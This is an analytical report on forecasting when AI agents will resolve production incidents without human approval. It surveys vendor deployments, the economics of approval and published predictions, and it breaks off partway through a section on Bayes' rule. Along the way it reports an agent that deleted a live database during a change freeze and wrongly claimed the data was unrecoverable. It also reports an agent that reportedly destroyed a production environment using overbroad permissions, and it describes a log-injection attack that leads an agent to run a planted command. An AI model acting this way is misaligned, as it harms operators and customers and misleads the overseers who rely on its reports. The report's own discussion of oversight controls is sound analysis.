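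Anthropic has a similar arrangement for continuous integration (CI), the system that tests its engineers' code before release. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a median of 14 minutes from when an incident opens to Claude's first analysis. One evening a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting switched on that morning and judged it safe to reverse. The colleague reversed it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. A CI failure mainly holds up Anthropic's own engineers, so a mistake there does less harm than one in a service with paying customers.

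The engineers who keep Claude running were more cautious. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team answered no. His team was still hiring despite having unlimited use of the model. He did call Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a rise in server errors, and it found a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then noticed that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, and that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 new accounts, most of them dormant. Claude had found a fraud that Palcuie would have reported as a bug.

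Claude was much worse at telling a cause from a correlation. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results for text they have already processed, and when they lose this cache they have to process long prompts again. Requests and errors then rise together on the graph. Each time Palcuie asked about such a graph, Claude attributed the errors to extra demand and recommended adding servers, when the remedy was to restore the cache. He had corrected it six or seven times. With a written rule, Claude recognised this case but still confused correlation with causation in others. Models have improved since March, but the problem persisted in October, when Rachleff and colleagues listed it among the errors that Devin Oncall's reviewing agent looks for.

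Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing Google engineers an investigating agent's suggested cause shortened the time to mitigation by 10% in a controlled comparison. Dashboards that assemble the evidence for each incident cut it by about 44%, but only on the incidents they support, and the paper does not describe a controlled comparison for that figure. If 10% is typical, most of the possible time savings depend on letting the agent act.

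### Fixes that wait for a person

At LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software features, three agents take an alert as far as a proposed code change (Salem, 2026, *Stories from the Factory Floor*). A triage agent investigates the alert and writes a plan if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real. A validating agent rechecks the evidence and can rewrite or reject the plan. An implementing agent then changes the code, working only in repositories on a fixed list, and asks the on-call engineer to review the change. Fixes that are ambiguous or unsafe, and faults that return after a fix, go to a person.

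Salem found it harder to get the agents to hand work to each other than to get each one to do its own job. In the first version, an emoji on a chat message started the next agent, and everything stalled whenever that signal failed. The team now passes work through tickets, which keep a record and allow retries. Salem gives no success rate.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends the same stopping point to its customers. One agent diagnoses the problem, Kiro writes the fix, and a developer must approve the fix before it goes live. At RV Tech, a joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen, Devin pulls the logs related to customers' reports and sorts the problems, and engineers review its analysis.

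Waiting for approval does little harm when a fix can wait until morning, but in an outage it prolongs the downtime. Vendors are therefore trying to reduce the wait. In December 2026 the start-up NeuBird introduced an agent that acts as incident commander, coordinating the response and bringing in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said the agent can roll out a security patch, with the customer's approvals, in "milliseconds to seconds" (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so either the customer has approved that kind of action in advance or the figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval.

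### Actions without approval

When Google's AI Operator acts alone on a minor incident, it always sends a request for its chosen mitigation to a separate control program instead of running the mitigation directly. That program does a dry run of the action, confirms that an open incident justifies it and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk looks high, the program blocks the action and refers it to an engineer. The agent's autonomy therefore depends on the action and its timing. For example, diverting traffic from a group of machines may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous at the regional peak.

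After acting, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if the alert does not clear. When it cannot find a cause, it passes its notes to an engineer. Engineers can stop every agent's actions at once with an emergency control. The system has run on thousands of incidents, but Google has not published how many it mitigated without approval or how often it was right.

Other companies let automated systems make changes without approval if the changes are easy to undo. The engineer who built Anthropic's CI agent also runs a separate agent under his own permissions that raises or lowers the share of traffic receiving a new feature. An earlier post in LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes an automatic system that reversed a faulty change before most users saw it. Both are close to the scripted rollback on Darin Pope's ladder.

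Cognition's customers seem to let its agent, Devin, do the most in production. At Reducto, which makes document-processing software, Devin often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a fix before it pages an engineer. A Reducto founder says engineers mostly don't get paged anymore. At AngelList, an investment platform for start-ups, Devin handled 50% of incidents from start to finish on its own.

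| Deployment | What the agent does without approval | What needs a person | Nearest Google level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RV Tech, Devin | Pulls logs and sorts reports | Acting on the analysis | L1 |
| Amazon's Kiro team | Investigates, posts findings, drafts fixes | Every fix, closing a ticket, changing severity | L1, with some L2 |
| LaunchDarkly's three agents | Investigate, plan, propose a code change | Accepting the change | L2 |
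| Anthropic's CI team | Investigates; a separate agent adjusts feature traffic | Code fixes | L2, with L3 for feature traffic |
| Google's AI Operator | Mitigates minor incidents | Critical operations | L2 and L3 |
| Reducto, Devin | Often fixes medium-severity problems | Reviewing proposed code | L2 and L3 |
| AngelList, Devin | Handles half of incidents end to end | The other half | Apparently L3 |

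The levels are approximate because most companies don't use Google's scale to describe their systems. None of these companies describes an L4 system, in which an agent handles unfamiliar incidents until the service is stable.

### What "50% of incidents" can mean

AngelList's 50% is the closest public figure to a measured rate of end-to-end resolution. Its usefulness for forecasting depends on which incidents Cognition counted and who chose them. Suppose a company gets 100 alerts in a month, of which 70 are false alarms or clear up by themselves and 30 are real incidents. If the agent resolves 15 of the real incidents, its resolution rate is 50% when only those are counted and 15% when all alerts are.

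| How the shop counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Real incidents that the agent resolved | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| The same, without 3 that came back within a week | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Only the 20 incidents of kinds the agent supports | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| All alerts that closed without a person | 85 of 100, or 85% |

The agent's work is the same in every row. Only the second row comes close to measuring the lasting repair that unattended operation requires, and a company has to follow each incident for days afterwards to calculate it. LaunchDarkly's agents make this possible by giving each fault a key built from its stable features. A fault that returns after a fix goes to a person instead of being counted as a new problem.

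Some published figures measure how often agents are used or help with an investigation, rather than how often they resolve incidents. Cognition's *How Modal uses Devin to investigate 80% of its incidents* counts incidents in which Devin produced a "useful early investigation" for Modal, which runs computing infrastructure for AI companies. Engineers still have to resolve those incidents. Anthropic says in its article that Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, which leaves out incidents with no report. Cognition also says Devin handles thousands of alerts a day, which measures use rather than accuracy.

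According to Rachleff and colleagues, Devin correctly identifies root causes 3.5 times as often as Sky, the tool AngelList had built for itself. If both investigated the same incidents, Sky was right in at most 29% of them, since Devin can't have been right in more than 100%. The ratio alone doesn't establish Devin's accuracy, which could be nearly 100%, or 35% if Sky's was 10%.

Every company in the table of deployments either sells agents or related tools, or appears as a seller's satisfied customer. Companies with disappointing trials have less reason to publish, and sellers have less reason to feature them. The sellers' accounts are therefore good evidence that someone has delegated a given action, but poor evidence of how often delegation works. Palcuie's account of Claude's weaknesses is more persuasive because his employer sells Claude.

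### When the agent caused the damage

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but a rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

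The other well-known case is an AWS outage in December 2025. According to Monachus (2026), a security advisory that relies on other accounts, the agent Kiro had operator-level permissions for fixing a bug. Those permissions also let it delete and recreate a production environment, which it reportedly did. Amazon called the outage "user error" and blamed misconfigured permissions, not the AI's behaviour. Monachus considers this defensible but incomplete, because fixing a bug should never have required such broad authority. The two accounts agree that the permissions were too broad but differ on whether the agent's choice of a drastic remedy was also a cause.

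According to the same advisory, Amazon began in March 2026 to require senior approval for all AI-assisted code in customer-facing parts of its retail business. The advisory also lists another outage, with no confirmed link to Kiro. A company can therefore delegate less to AI after an accident, and a forecast that treats each delegation as permanent will be too optimistic.

Both agents were doing development work with access to production, not serving on call, so the cases show what excessive permissions can lead to but are little evidence of how agents handle incidents. They are also not enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody has published how many changes such agents made without trouble.

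### Why companies hold back

Many engineers blame agents' limits on missing context more than on the models. Senior SREs who met in Bengaluru in July 2026 broadly agreed that model quality was not the bottleneck, according to a contributor's account published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes. An agent needs to know what changed in the code, what the infrastructure looks like now, how the system is behaving and what the staff have learned from past failures. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) likewise argues that ordinary coding agents can already investigate a Kubernetes cluster. Metaview, a recruitment software company, found that its engineers spent most of their time collecting data and usually identified the cause quickly once they had it.

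Wrong context can be worse than none, because an agent will confidently follow an outdated instruction. On Amazon's Kiro team, one outdated line in a reference document caused errors in several tickets before anyone noticed. The system that saved lessons for the agent also once stored raw ticket comments as advice, and the agent followed them in later sessions.

Better models will remove part of this obstacle. Rachleff and colleagues think a capable agent could work out much of a company's environment during each investigation, given enough time. But it could not discover what nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its standby database. Estimates of preparation time vary with how much the agent is meant to do. Anthropic's CI team set up its agent in hours, but the team also wrote a 617-line guide for a single class of bug. The Kiro team maintains 107 such guides and has made hundreds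 of corrections.

Giving agents permission to act in production requires engineering work, even with smarter models. Google wants every tool that agents use to have a rehearsal mode, limits on how fast an agent can act, and checks that prevent any caller from taking down production. At LaunchDarkly, agents that worked well when an engineer ran them by hand could do nothing in the cloud until the team connected them to its monitoring tools. Coding agents could shorten the work by helping to build these controls.

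Even a very capable agent needs limits, because attackers can mislead it. Slides from a March 2026 talk at SREcon, a USENIX conference, describe an attacker who makes an application write a malicious command into its logs. An agent that reads the logs during an incident may then carry out the command.

Someone also has to answer for what the agent does. According to the CNCF account from Bengaluru, risk officers and regulators will demand a record of each action, including what the agent saw, which rules applied, which version of the model it used and which explanations it rejected. LaunchDarkly's agents propose code under the name of the employee who authorised their connection, so the record does not clearly distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's. For this reason, Google requires each agent to have its own identity. Improving the models does not by itself produce such records,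 and frequent upgrades make it harder to reconstruct an old decision.

Another obstacle that better models don't remove is the damage a wrong action can do. They make mistakes rarer, but deleting a database does just as much damage. Backups and gradual releases limit the damage, while the growing volume of AI-written code may increase it. Google is preparing for up to four times as many code changes. Rollbacks are among the safest actions to delegate, but they are becoming less safe because, when dozens of changes go live in quick succession, a rollback may also remove a security fix that arrived after the faulty change. Google's answer is to switch off only the faulty feature or have AI write a small correction, but companies can't yet do that reliably.

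The growth in code is also a reason to delegate sooner. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google can hold its operating costs steady only if agents carry out mitigations as well as suggest them.

### The price of approval

Approval is worth its delay only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Suppose approval adds *w* minutes of downtime, the reviewer catches a share *c* of wrong actions, and each wrong action costs *F* minutes. Ignoring the time needed to replace a rejected fix, the operator loses less service without approval when the agent's success rate *p* satisfies

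*p ≥ 1 − w / (c × F)*

At the shop, an engineer might take ten minutes to wake up and review a fix, and might catch 80% of mistakes. If a mistake would lose the shop 120 minutes, requiring approval is worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 90% of the time. If the agent could delete the order database and lose the shop 10,000 minutes, approval is worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

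The SREcon slides warn that people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. If the shop's engineer caught only 20% of the 120-minute mistakes, approval would stop being worthwhile at an agent success rate of 58%. The agent would still need a 79% success rate to do as well as an engineer working without it, so it would not yet be safe to leave alone. Between those two rates, the shop should have the engineer handle the incident, since approving the agent's fixes would give a false sense of control.

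Supervision may also get worse as agents improve. Kalache (2026), a former SRE at LinkedIn, points out in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents take over those incidents, engineers will have less practice when a hard one arrives. Palcuie shares this concern and adds that engineers who get woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause, but lose that reason if an agent handles the fault every night without waking them.

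Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when the work has outgrown them, and they want SREs to design the limits within which agents operate. That may suit a company with Google's layers of automatic protection, but letting manual skills fade is riskier for a smaller company that relies on one engineer as its last resort.

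If engineers' skills do decline, companies could delegate to agents sooner for a bad reason. Suppose the shop's engineers come to need 60 minutes to end an outage instead of 30. By the break-even rule, the success rate the agent needs falls from 79% to 54%, although the agent has not improved.

Some incidents will need people however good the models become, because the agent may depend on the system that has failed. Part of Palcuie's job is to fix Claude without using it. The Kiro team's agent runs on the service the team maintains, so a complete failure of that service could disable the agent too. Google requires contingency plans for failures of its AI systems, and a company with no such plan cannot safely do without an on-call engineer.

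### How long the lag might be

These delays do not simply add up. A company can write guides and build controls before the models are good enough, and the preparation then causes no delay. A more realistic version of the earlier formula is

*date of deployment = the later of A and P, plus R*

*A* is the date agents can do the work, *P* is the date the company is ready to let them, and *R* is the time it needs to build a convincing record. If agents can handle the shop's overloads in January 2027, the shop is ready in July, and the record takes three months, deployment comes in October, a lag of nine months. If agents had been able to do it a year earlier, deployment would still come in October 2027, and the lag would be 21 months. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about the models but keeps the lag fixed may therefore predict too early a date.

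How long it takes to build a track record depends on the number of incidents. The shop has four a month, so it would need 25 years to show the 99.75% success rate required for its most destructive action. A team with 250 cases a month, as many as the Kiro agent investigates, would need about five months if every case called for that action and someone checked the result. If only one case in ten called for it, the team would need four years.

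Frequent model upgrades limit the success rate a company can demonstrate. If a team handles four relevant cases a month, changes its model every four months and starts a new record each time, it collects only 16 cases per model. Even without a failure, the team can show with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate is at least about 83%. Over the same four months without a failure, a team with 25 cases a month can show at least 97%, and one with 250 can show at least 99.7%. Faster progress in AI lowers these limits because each model is in use for less time.

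Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A mitigation counts as correct only if it exactly matches the verified answer, including the program and version. Google can test a new model on hundreds of these incidents in its first night. The tests can show whether the model chooses the right action, but not how the live system would have responded.

The deployments allow a rough check on the lag. METR's 50% horizon passed 45 minutes, the upper end of Yildiz's range for a diagnosis, in early 2025. The 80% horizon passed it around the end of that year, if it was a fifth of the 50% horizon. The Kiro team's agent had completed thousands of runs by August 2026. At 250 a month, even 2,000 runs would take eight months, so the agent may have started around December 2025. On those assumptions, the lag for unattended diagnosis was about ten months from the 50% horizon and close to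 zero from the 80% horizon. The lag from the 50% horizon could have been as long as 18 months if many of the runs were not investigations.

The lag for action without approval has been close to zero or even negative on selected incidents. Google let AI Operator mitigate minor incidents months before any agent had a perfect score on SREGym-Lite. *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper describing this to 28 May 2026. AngelList was already letting Devin finish incidents when Cognition announced the product in October. Both companies could start early because they delegated only some incidents. Opinions can also change quickly, as Nawaz Dhandala's did within six months.

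For companies that adopt early, a reasonable guess is a lag of up to a year for investigation and up to two years for reversible fixes to common failures. For destructive actions, a lag of three years or more seems likely unless the company has very many incidents or can rehearse them realistically. This last estimate is the weakest because no company in the table reports delegating such actions.

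Typical companies will probably take longer. There appears to be no independent survey of how many teams let agents change production without approval. According to the CNCF account, most organisations are somewhere between AI that assists and AI that acts alone, and fully autonomous operations would not arrive in 2026. But that account is one participant's impression of a single day-long event on AI in operations, and the people who attended are likely to be ahead of their industry.

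## Published predictions and their record

Most public predictions about AI in operations come from companies that sell agents or from Gartner, a research firm that advises their buyers. Few include a method that others could repeat. Two of the public predictions have deadlines at the end of December 2026, and telecom operators made similar promises for 2025, so readers can check how such predictions turn out.

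### Two forecasts for 2026

In January, CNCF (2026) published predictions for the coming year, including one headed "Full autonomy in detection and remediation". CNCF predicted that agents would foresee outages before users noticed anything. When an incident occurred, an agent would find the cause, match it to a written procedure and carry out the fix, such as restarting a service, rolling back a change or diverting traffic. The forecast was a judgement based on industry signals and conversations with platform engineers at large companies. Its text is more cautious than its heading, using "may" and "could" several times.

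A more definite forecast followed in February, in Grafana Labs' *The rise of agentic AI in production* (2026). Spiros Xanthos, a guest on the company's podcast, expected "maybe the majority of incidents" to have an automated resolution by the end of the year, and agents to be about as good at this work as a senior software engineer. His company, Resolve AI, sells agents for incidents. Cyril Tovena, who works on Grafana Labs' AI assistant, was also optimistic but gave no date. He thought vendors would have to earn customers' trust before agents could roll back or change code directly.

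Neither forecast will come true for the industry as a whole. *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's October estimate that nearly 0% of organisations use agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations. Even if the true figure were 5%, and agents at all those organisations handled half of incidents, as Devin does at AngelList, agents would resolve only 2.5% of the total, assuming organisations have similar numbers of incidents. Xanthos could be right about his own customers, but he did not say whose incidents he meant.

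Both forecasts got the direction right. Google and AngelList let agents act alone on some incidents, and rollbacks and restarts are among the first actions companies delegate. Xanthos was also partly right about agents' ability. Agents now get perfect scores on SREGym-Lite, but the best model averages only 59% on Incident-Arena, where repairs have to last.

Buyers were already disappointed with AI projects when these forecasts appeared. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in November and December 2025, who reported that only 28% of AI projects had fully succeeded and 20% had failed outright. They saw failures most often in automatic repair, "self-healing" infrastructure and agents that manage workflows, and many said they had expected too much too fast. Models have improved so much since then that the survey is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but it is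 better evidence of how far most companies were from full autonomy at the start of 2026.

### What Gartner's percentages count

Gartner forecasts that 85% of enterprises will use AI tools for site reliability engineering by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025. The widely repeated forecast comes from a guide by Daniel Betts, Chris Saunderson and Hassan Ennaciri, dated 26 January 2026. CAST AI's *Download the Gartner Market Guide for AI Site Reliability Engineering Tooling* gives the full reference, and IT Brief's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026) also attributes the forecast to Gartner. *SRE 2029*, an article by Rootly, which sells such tools, cites a LinkedIn post for the figure and doesn't name the forecaster. CAST AI and Komodor both appear in the guide as vendors, so they have a reason to publicise the forecast. Gartner describes its publications as opinions.

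The 85% refers to companies that use a tool, whatever the tool does. A company would count even if its agent only posted a diagnosis and waited for an engineer, so the forecast could come true with someone still on call at every one of those companies.

Gartner has made several other forecasts, each with a different measure. In June 2026 it predicted that 60% of IT operations tools would include AI agents by 2028, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Agents Will Be Applied In 60% Of All IT Operations Tools* (2026). This measures product features, which customers may never switch on. In December 2025 Gartner predicted that 70% of enterprises will deploy agentic AI in infrastructure operations by 2029, and that the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop will fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% in 2028, according to Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026*. The October 2026 forecast is that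 half of organisations will use agents with minimal human involvement by 2030, which is the most autonomy any of these forecasts describes.

Gartner gives only a start and end value for each forecast. The table fills in the years between using a logistic curve, which adoption of a new technology often roughly follows. On this curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. The table treats "less than 5%" as 5% and "nearly 0%" as 1%.

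| Year | Use AI tools for SRE | Deploy agentic AI in operations | Use agents with minimal human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% | |
| 2026 | 14% | 12% | 1% |
| 2027 | 35% | 26% | 3% |
| 2028 | 64% | 47% | 9% |
| 2029 | 85% | 70% | 24% |
| 2030 | | | 50% |

On these curves, 85% of companies use the tools in 2029, but only 24% let agents work with little human involvement. The last column is sensitive to its starting value. If "nearly 0%" means 0.1%, its 2028 figure is 3% instead of 9%.

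Gartner's forecast that 60% of workflows will have no human in the loop by 2028 is hard to reconcile with that column, although the analyst Jonathan Forest worked on one forecast and presented the other. Both can be right if most of those workflows are minor, or if "in the loop" excludes an engineer who watches an agent without approving its actions, which Forest calls "human-on-the-loop". Whether an engineer still has to watch the agent matters a lot for predicting when engineers can stop being on call.

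Gartner (2025) surveyed more than 700 chief information officers, who expected AI alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030 and people using AI to do the other 75%. The forecast covers all IT work, so it gives no date for when AI will handle incidents.

### What practitioners expect

Neither Nawaz Dhandala nor Darin Pope thinks AI agents are ready to fix production unattended, but on DevOps Paradox they disagreed about whether to give an agent the pager. Dhandala would do so today if the agent ran on a leading model rather than one the company hosted itself. Pope did not think he could.

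They also differed over where an agent could practise. Dhandala would let it make and ship fixes on its own in a test environment. Pope replied that many teams have no test environment, or have one that takes three hours to start. If he is right, those teams can build an agent's track record only in production, where incidents are few and mistakes reach customers. Neither gave a date by which his view could be proved wrong.

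Niall Murphy, an editor of Google's first SRE book, questioned whether incidents are the right thing to forecast. In his SREcon talk *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, Murphy (2025) imagined an "SRE Oracle", a machine that could do the whole job perfectly, and asked what it would have to do. He used a pyramid devised by Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer, which has monitoring at the bottom, followed by incident response, postmortems, testing and releases, capacity planning, development and the product itself. Murphy warned on one slide that an AI SRE is not the same thing as incident response.

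An agent that resolved every incident would therefore have taken over only part of production operations. The other parts won't necessarily take longer to automate. Nobody at Dhandala's company writes code by hand any more, for example, though the results of capacity planning can take months to judge.

Murphy gave no date for such a machine. His reasons to expect one included METR's trend, the money going into AI, and people's habit of assuming that their own speciality is safe from automation. The possible limits he listed included errors that accumulate over repeated trials and agents' trouble weighing short-term gains against long-term ones. He also expected risk to become more concentrated as companies come to rely on a few central platforms that respond to trouble in similar ways. If a thousand companies used the same agent and a cloud outage misled it, all of them could make the same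 mistake at once, and tests that run one agent on one service cannot measure that risk.

AWS's *Cloud Engineer's Log, Stardate 2031* is a fictional account of the end of on-call work. In one night in April 2031, agents resolve three critical incidents, including a slowdown that they trace to a badly configured pool of database connections. An engineer reads about all three over coffee. AWS calls the story "a thought exercise, not a prediction, but the trajectory is real", and then recommends its own agent products.

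The story's conditions are more useful than its date. Teams begin giving agents whole areas of work, including rollback decisions, a year or two after 2025, so even in AWS's optimistic version the transition takes about four years. Fixed limits still prevent any agent from shutting down too much capacity at once. Engineers practise handling incidents by hand every month and step in when something falls outside an agent's training.

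The table brings these predictions together with one from the AI Futures Project, which has no agents to sell.

| Forecaster | Made | Event predicted | Method | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information officers, surveyed by Gartner | July 2025 | AI alone does 25% of IT work by 2030 | Survey | Gartner sells research to IT leaders |
| Gartner, via Itential | December 2025 | Humans in the loop in 40% of workflows by 2028; 70% of enterprises deploy agentic AI by 2029 | Judgement | As above; Itential sells controls for agents |
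| CNCF | January 2026 | Autonomous detection and repair in 2026 | Judgement | Industry foundation with many vendors as members |
| Gartner, via CAST AI | January 2026 | 85% of enterprises use AI tools for SRE by 2029 | Judgement | Gartner sells research; CAST AI sells such tools |
| Spiros Xanthos, via Grafana Labs | February 2026 | Agents resolve most incidents by the end of 2026 | Judgement | Sells agents for incidents |
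| Gartner, via FinTech BizNews | June 2026 | Agents in 60% of IT operations tools by 2028 | Judgement | Sells research |
| Gartner, via Gibson | October 2026 | Half of organisations use agents with minimal human involvement by 2030 | Judgement | Sells research |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI surpasses human AI researchers in 2027 | Trends and a model | None in operations; they argue for a pause in AI development |
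| Nawaz Dhandala, via DevOps Paradox | November 2026 | An agent can take the pager now, with a human approving fixes | Judgement | Sells incident software |
| Darin Pope, via DevOps Paradox | November 2026 | No unattended fixes for the next few years | Judgement | Hosts the podcast |
| AWS | Undated | Agents resolve a night's incidents alone in 2031 | Fiction | Sells agents |

None of the forecasts about operations extrapolates from a test, although tests such as SREGym now exist.

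### From AI research to operations

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The forecast's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself may account for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, the forecast calculates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and it uses several methods to project a date, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

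AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported little change. At that point, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's estimate implied three months later.

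The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. By November, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Publishing its errors makes the group easier to trust, but a forecast date that has moved by a year or more within months should carry a wide margin of error.

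Applying the 2027 date to operations requires assuming that skill at research carries over to live systems. A failed experiment wastes computing time, whereas a failed repair can prolong an outage, so AI could replace researchers before it is reliable enough for destructive actions. The definition also covers only researchers, so a company could meet it and still need people to keep the researchers' computers running. OpenAI's internal agents have succeeded more at some kinds of work than others, which is another reason to doubt that research skill carries over.

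Another of the group's milestones, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, requires no such assumption because those tasks would include handling incidents. Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance of reaching it before 2028. Operators would still need affordable access to that AI and time to trust it. If it arrived at the end of 2027 and the lags estimated for early adopters held, they would delegate reversible fixes to it by the end of 2029 and destructive actions in late 2030 or later. AI that capable might shorten the lags by building the controls and rehearsing the failures itself.

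### Telecom operators' targets for 2025

Telecom operators set a date for a similar handover before today's agents existed. In September 2023, 31 operators committed to reaching Level 4 on their industry alliance TM Forum's scale by the end of 2025, according to the IT services company TCS. The scale runs from Level 0, fully manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous, as Bain explains. At Level 4, according to TM Forum, the network makes its own decisions instead of just following automation that people have defined. Google's Level 4 belongs to a separate scale.

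Most operators were far from Level 4. RCR Wireless' *Rethinking the race to Level 4* (2025) reported that 4% of operators had reached it, and IBM found that 6% ran highly autonomous networks. In 2026 an Accenture study found 79% of operators still at level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. These figures cover the whole industry, so the 31 operators that made the commitment may have done better.

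About the same share of operators expected to reach Level 4 across several surveys, but the expected date moved back by four years. In the figures RCR Wireless gives, 23% of operators expected to reach it by 2026. IBM projected 22% within three years, and Accenture, a little later, projected 22% by 2030. The surveys asked different people, so the close match between the percentages is partly luck.

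Later descriptions of the target made it easier to meet. By November 2024, *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, 2024) described operators as aiming for Level 4 in "some of their operations". In 2025, TM Forum's chief executive described the original goal as Level 4 "in key domains", according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. Perhaps the goal always had that limit and TCS's summary left it out. Either way, people in the industry spent years saying "Level 4 by 2025" without agreeing on what it covered.

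Results look better when they are reported for a narrower unit, such as one part of the network or one type of job. Heavy Reading (2025) surveyed 107 operators, 51 of which had taken a formal assessment. Just under half of those 51 had reached Level 4 or 5 in their two most advanced parts of the network. China Mobile counts "high-value scenarios", which are specific jobs such as monitoring changes. It had eight at Level 4 in 2024 and 13 by June 2025, according to STL Partners' *China Mobile*, and 21 in 2026, according to Developing Telecoms. The rising count doesn't show how much of the network still needs people.

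STL Partners reports that a system China Mobile built with Huawei automatically fixed all software faults in one kind of network, and that major network faults fell by 80% overall. The operators reached first delegation roughly on time but missed their targets for unattended operation by years. The 2026 forecasts for software show the same split.

Telecoms may be too pessimistic a comparison. Accenture blamed old business systems and a shortage of skilled staff, and many younger software companies have fewer old systems to connect. The operators also set their target without knowing whether AI would be good enough, whereas agents can already handle many incidents in tests. But many other large companies also have old systems and too few skilled staff. In Gartner's survey, 38% of leaders who had setbacks blamed skills gaps, and the same share blamed poor or missing data.

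### Machine-learning tools before agents

The closest predecessors of today's agents are the machine-learning tools that vendors began selling in the late 2010s under the name AIOps. They look for anomalies in operations data and group related alerts. CNCF's January forecast uses "AIOps 1.0" for software that suggests a fix and "AIOps 2.0" for software that carries one out, which the earlier tools did not do. Grafana Labs' *From RCA to Autonomous Ops* (2026), the listing for the episode with Xanthos, lists a segment on why AIOps struggled.

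That history shows where the tools ended up, but not how often the analysts who forecast their adoption were right. More recently, the research firm IDC found strong optimism about AI in networking in its 2024 and 2025 surveys. The share of organisations making "substantial use" of it nevertheless stayed at about 32% going into 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Infrastructure AI stalls before ROI, research finds*. This is a reason to discount the chief information officers' 25%, which is also based on what buyers expect of themselves.

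In 2026, forecasts of adoption were mostly too early, while Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project expected AI to become capable later than it did. Correcting both errors would mean predicting sufficient ability earlier and a longer lag before deployment, which may leave the predicted deployment date about the same.

Adoption can also speed up suddenly. Tovena recalled that many of his colleagues at Grafana Labs were sceptical of AI until they tried Claude Code, and that people who had opposed coding agents running in the background later found them natural. Xanthos expected a similar shift in operations in 2026. Coding agents were easier to trust, though, because engineers and tests can catch a bad change before release, while a bad action in production affects users immediately.

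## What evidence would confirm or refute a predicted date

The prediction "agents will handle most incidents by 2028" is too vague to check. If agents diagnose every incident in 2028 but engineers carry out every fix, both the forecaster and a critic could claim to be right. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as handling an incident, and on how much evidence from before 2028 should change their estimates.

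### Questions that can be settled

A question can be settled only if it specifies which organisations and incidents count, what actions the agent must take, in what share of incidents, over what period, and who judges the result. Below is one such question for each of the three events that a date can refer to. The thresholds are suggestions.

- Test ability: By the end of 2027, will an agent pass at least 90% of 300 incidents that an independent body has drawn at random from the records of ten or more companies and rebuilt on copies of their systems? To pass, the agent must restore service without help, do no other damage and leave a repair that holds for 24 hours.
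- First delegation: In a random survey of 500 organisations with engineers on call, will at least a quarter report that an agent carried out a mitigation in production without anyone's approval during the last three months of 2027? Scripts with a fixed remedy don't count.
- Unattended operation: At more than half of 100 companies chosen at random, will agents resolve most of the incidents of 2028 with no engineer on call? An incident counts if it would have paged someone under the alert rules in force on 1 January. The agent gets no credit if a person made any decision before the verified recovery, or if the fault returned within seven days. An outside auditor checks a sample of the records.

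The delegation question is about how many organisations have handed this work to AI, because Google and AngelList have already shown that some will. Fixing the alert rules in advance stops a company from improving its result by deleting alerts. If nobody pays for the survey or the audit, the question should be void, since missing data is not evidence that agents failed.

Whether a predicted date is confirmed can depend on which incidents are counted. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network equipment at Microsoft Azure. They resolve more than 90% of incidents with "well-understood failure modes", but only "the majority" of incidents in the categories they support. Malik does not say how many incidents fall outside those categories. If half did, and the agents resolved 60% of the rest, they would resolve 30% of all incidents.

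### How far an observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis after an observation:

*new probability = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)*

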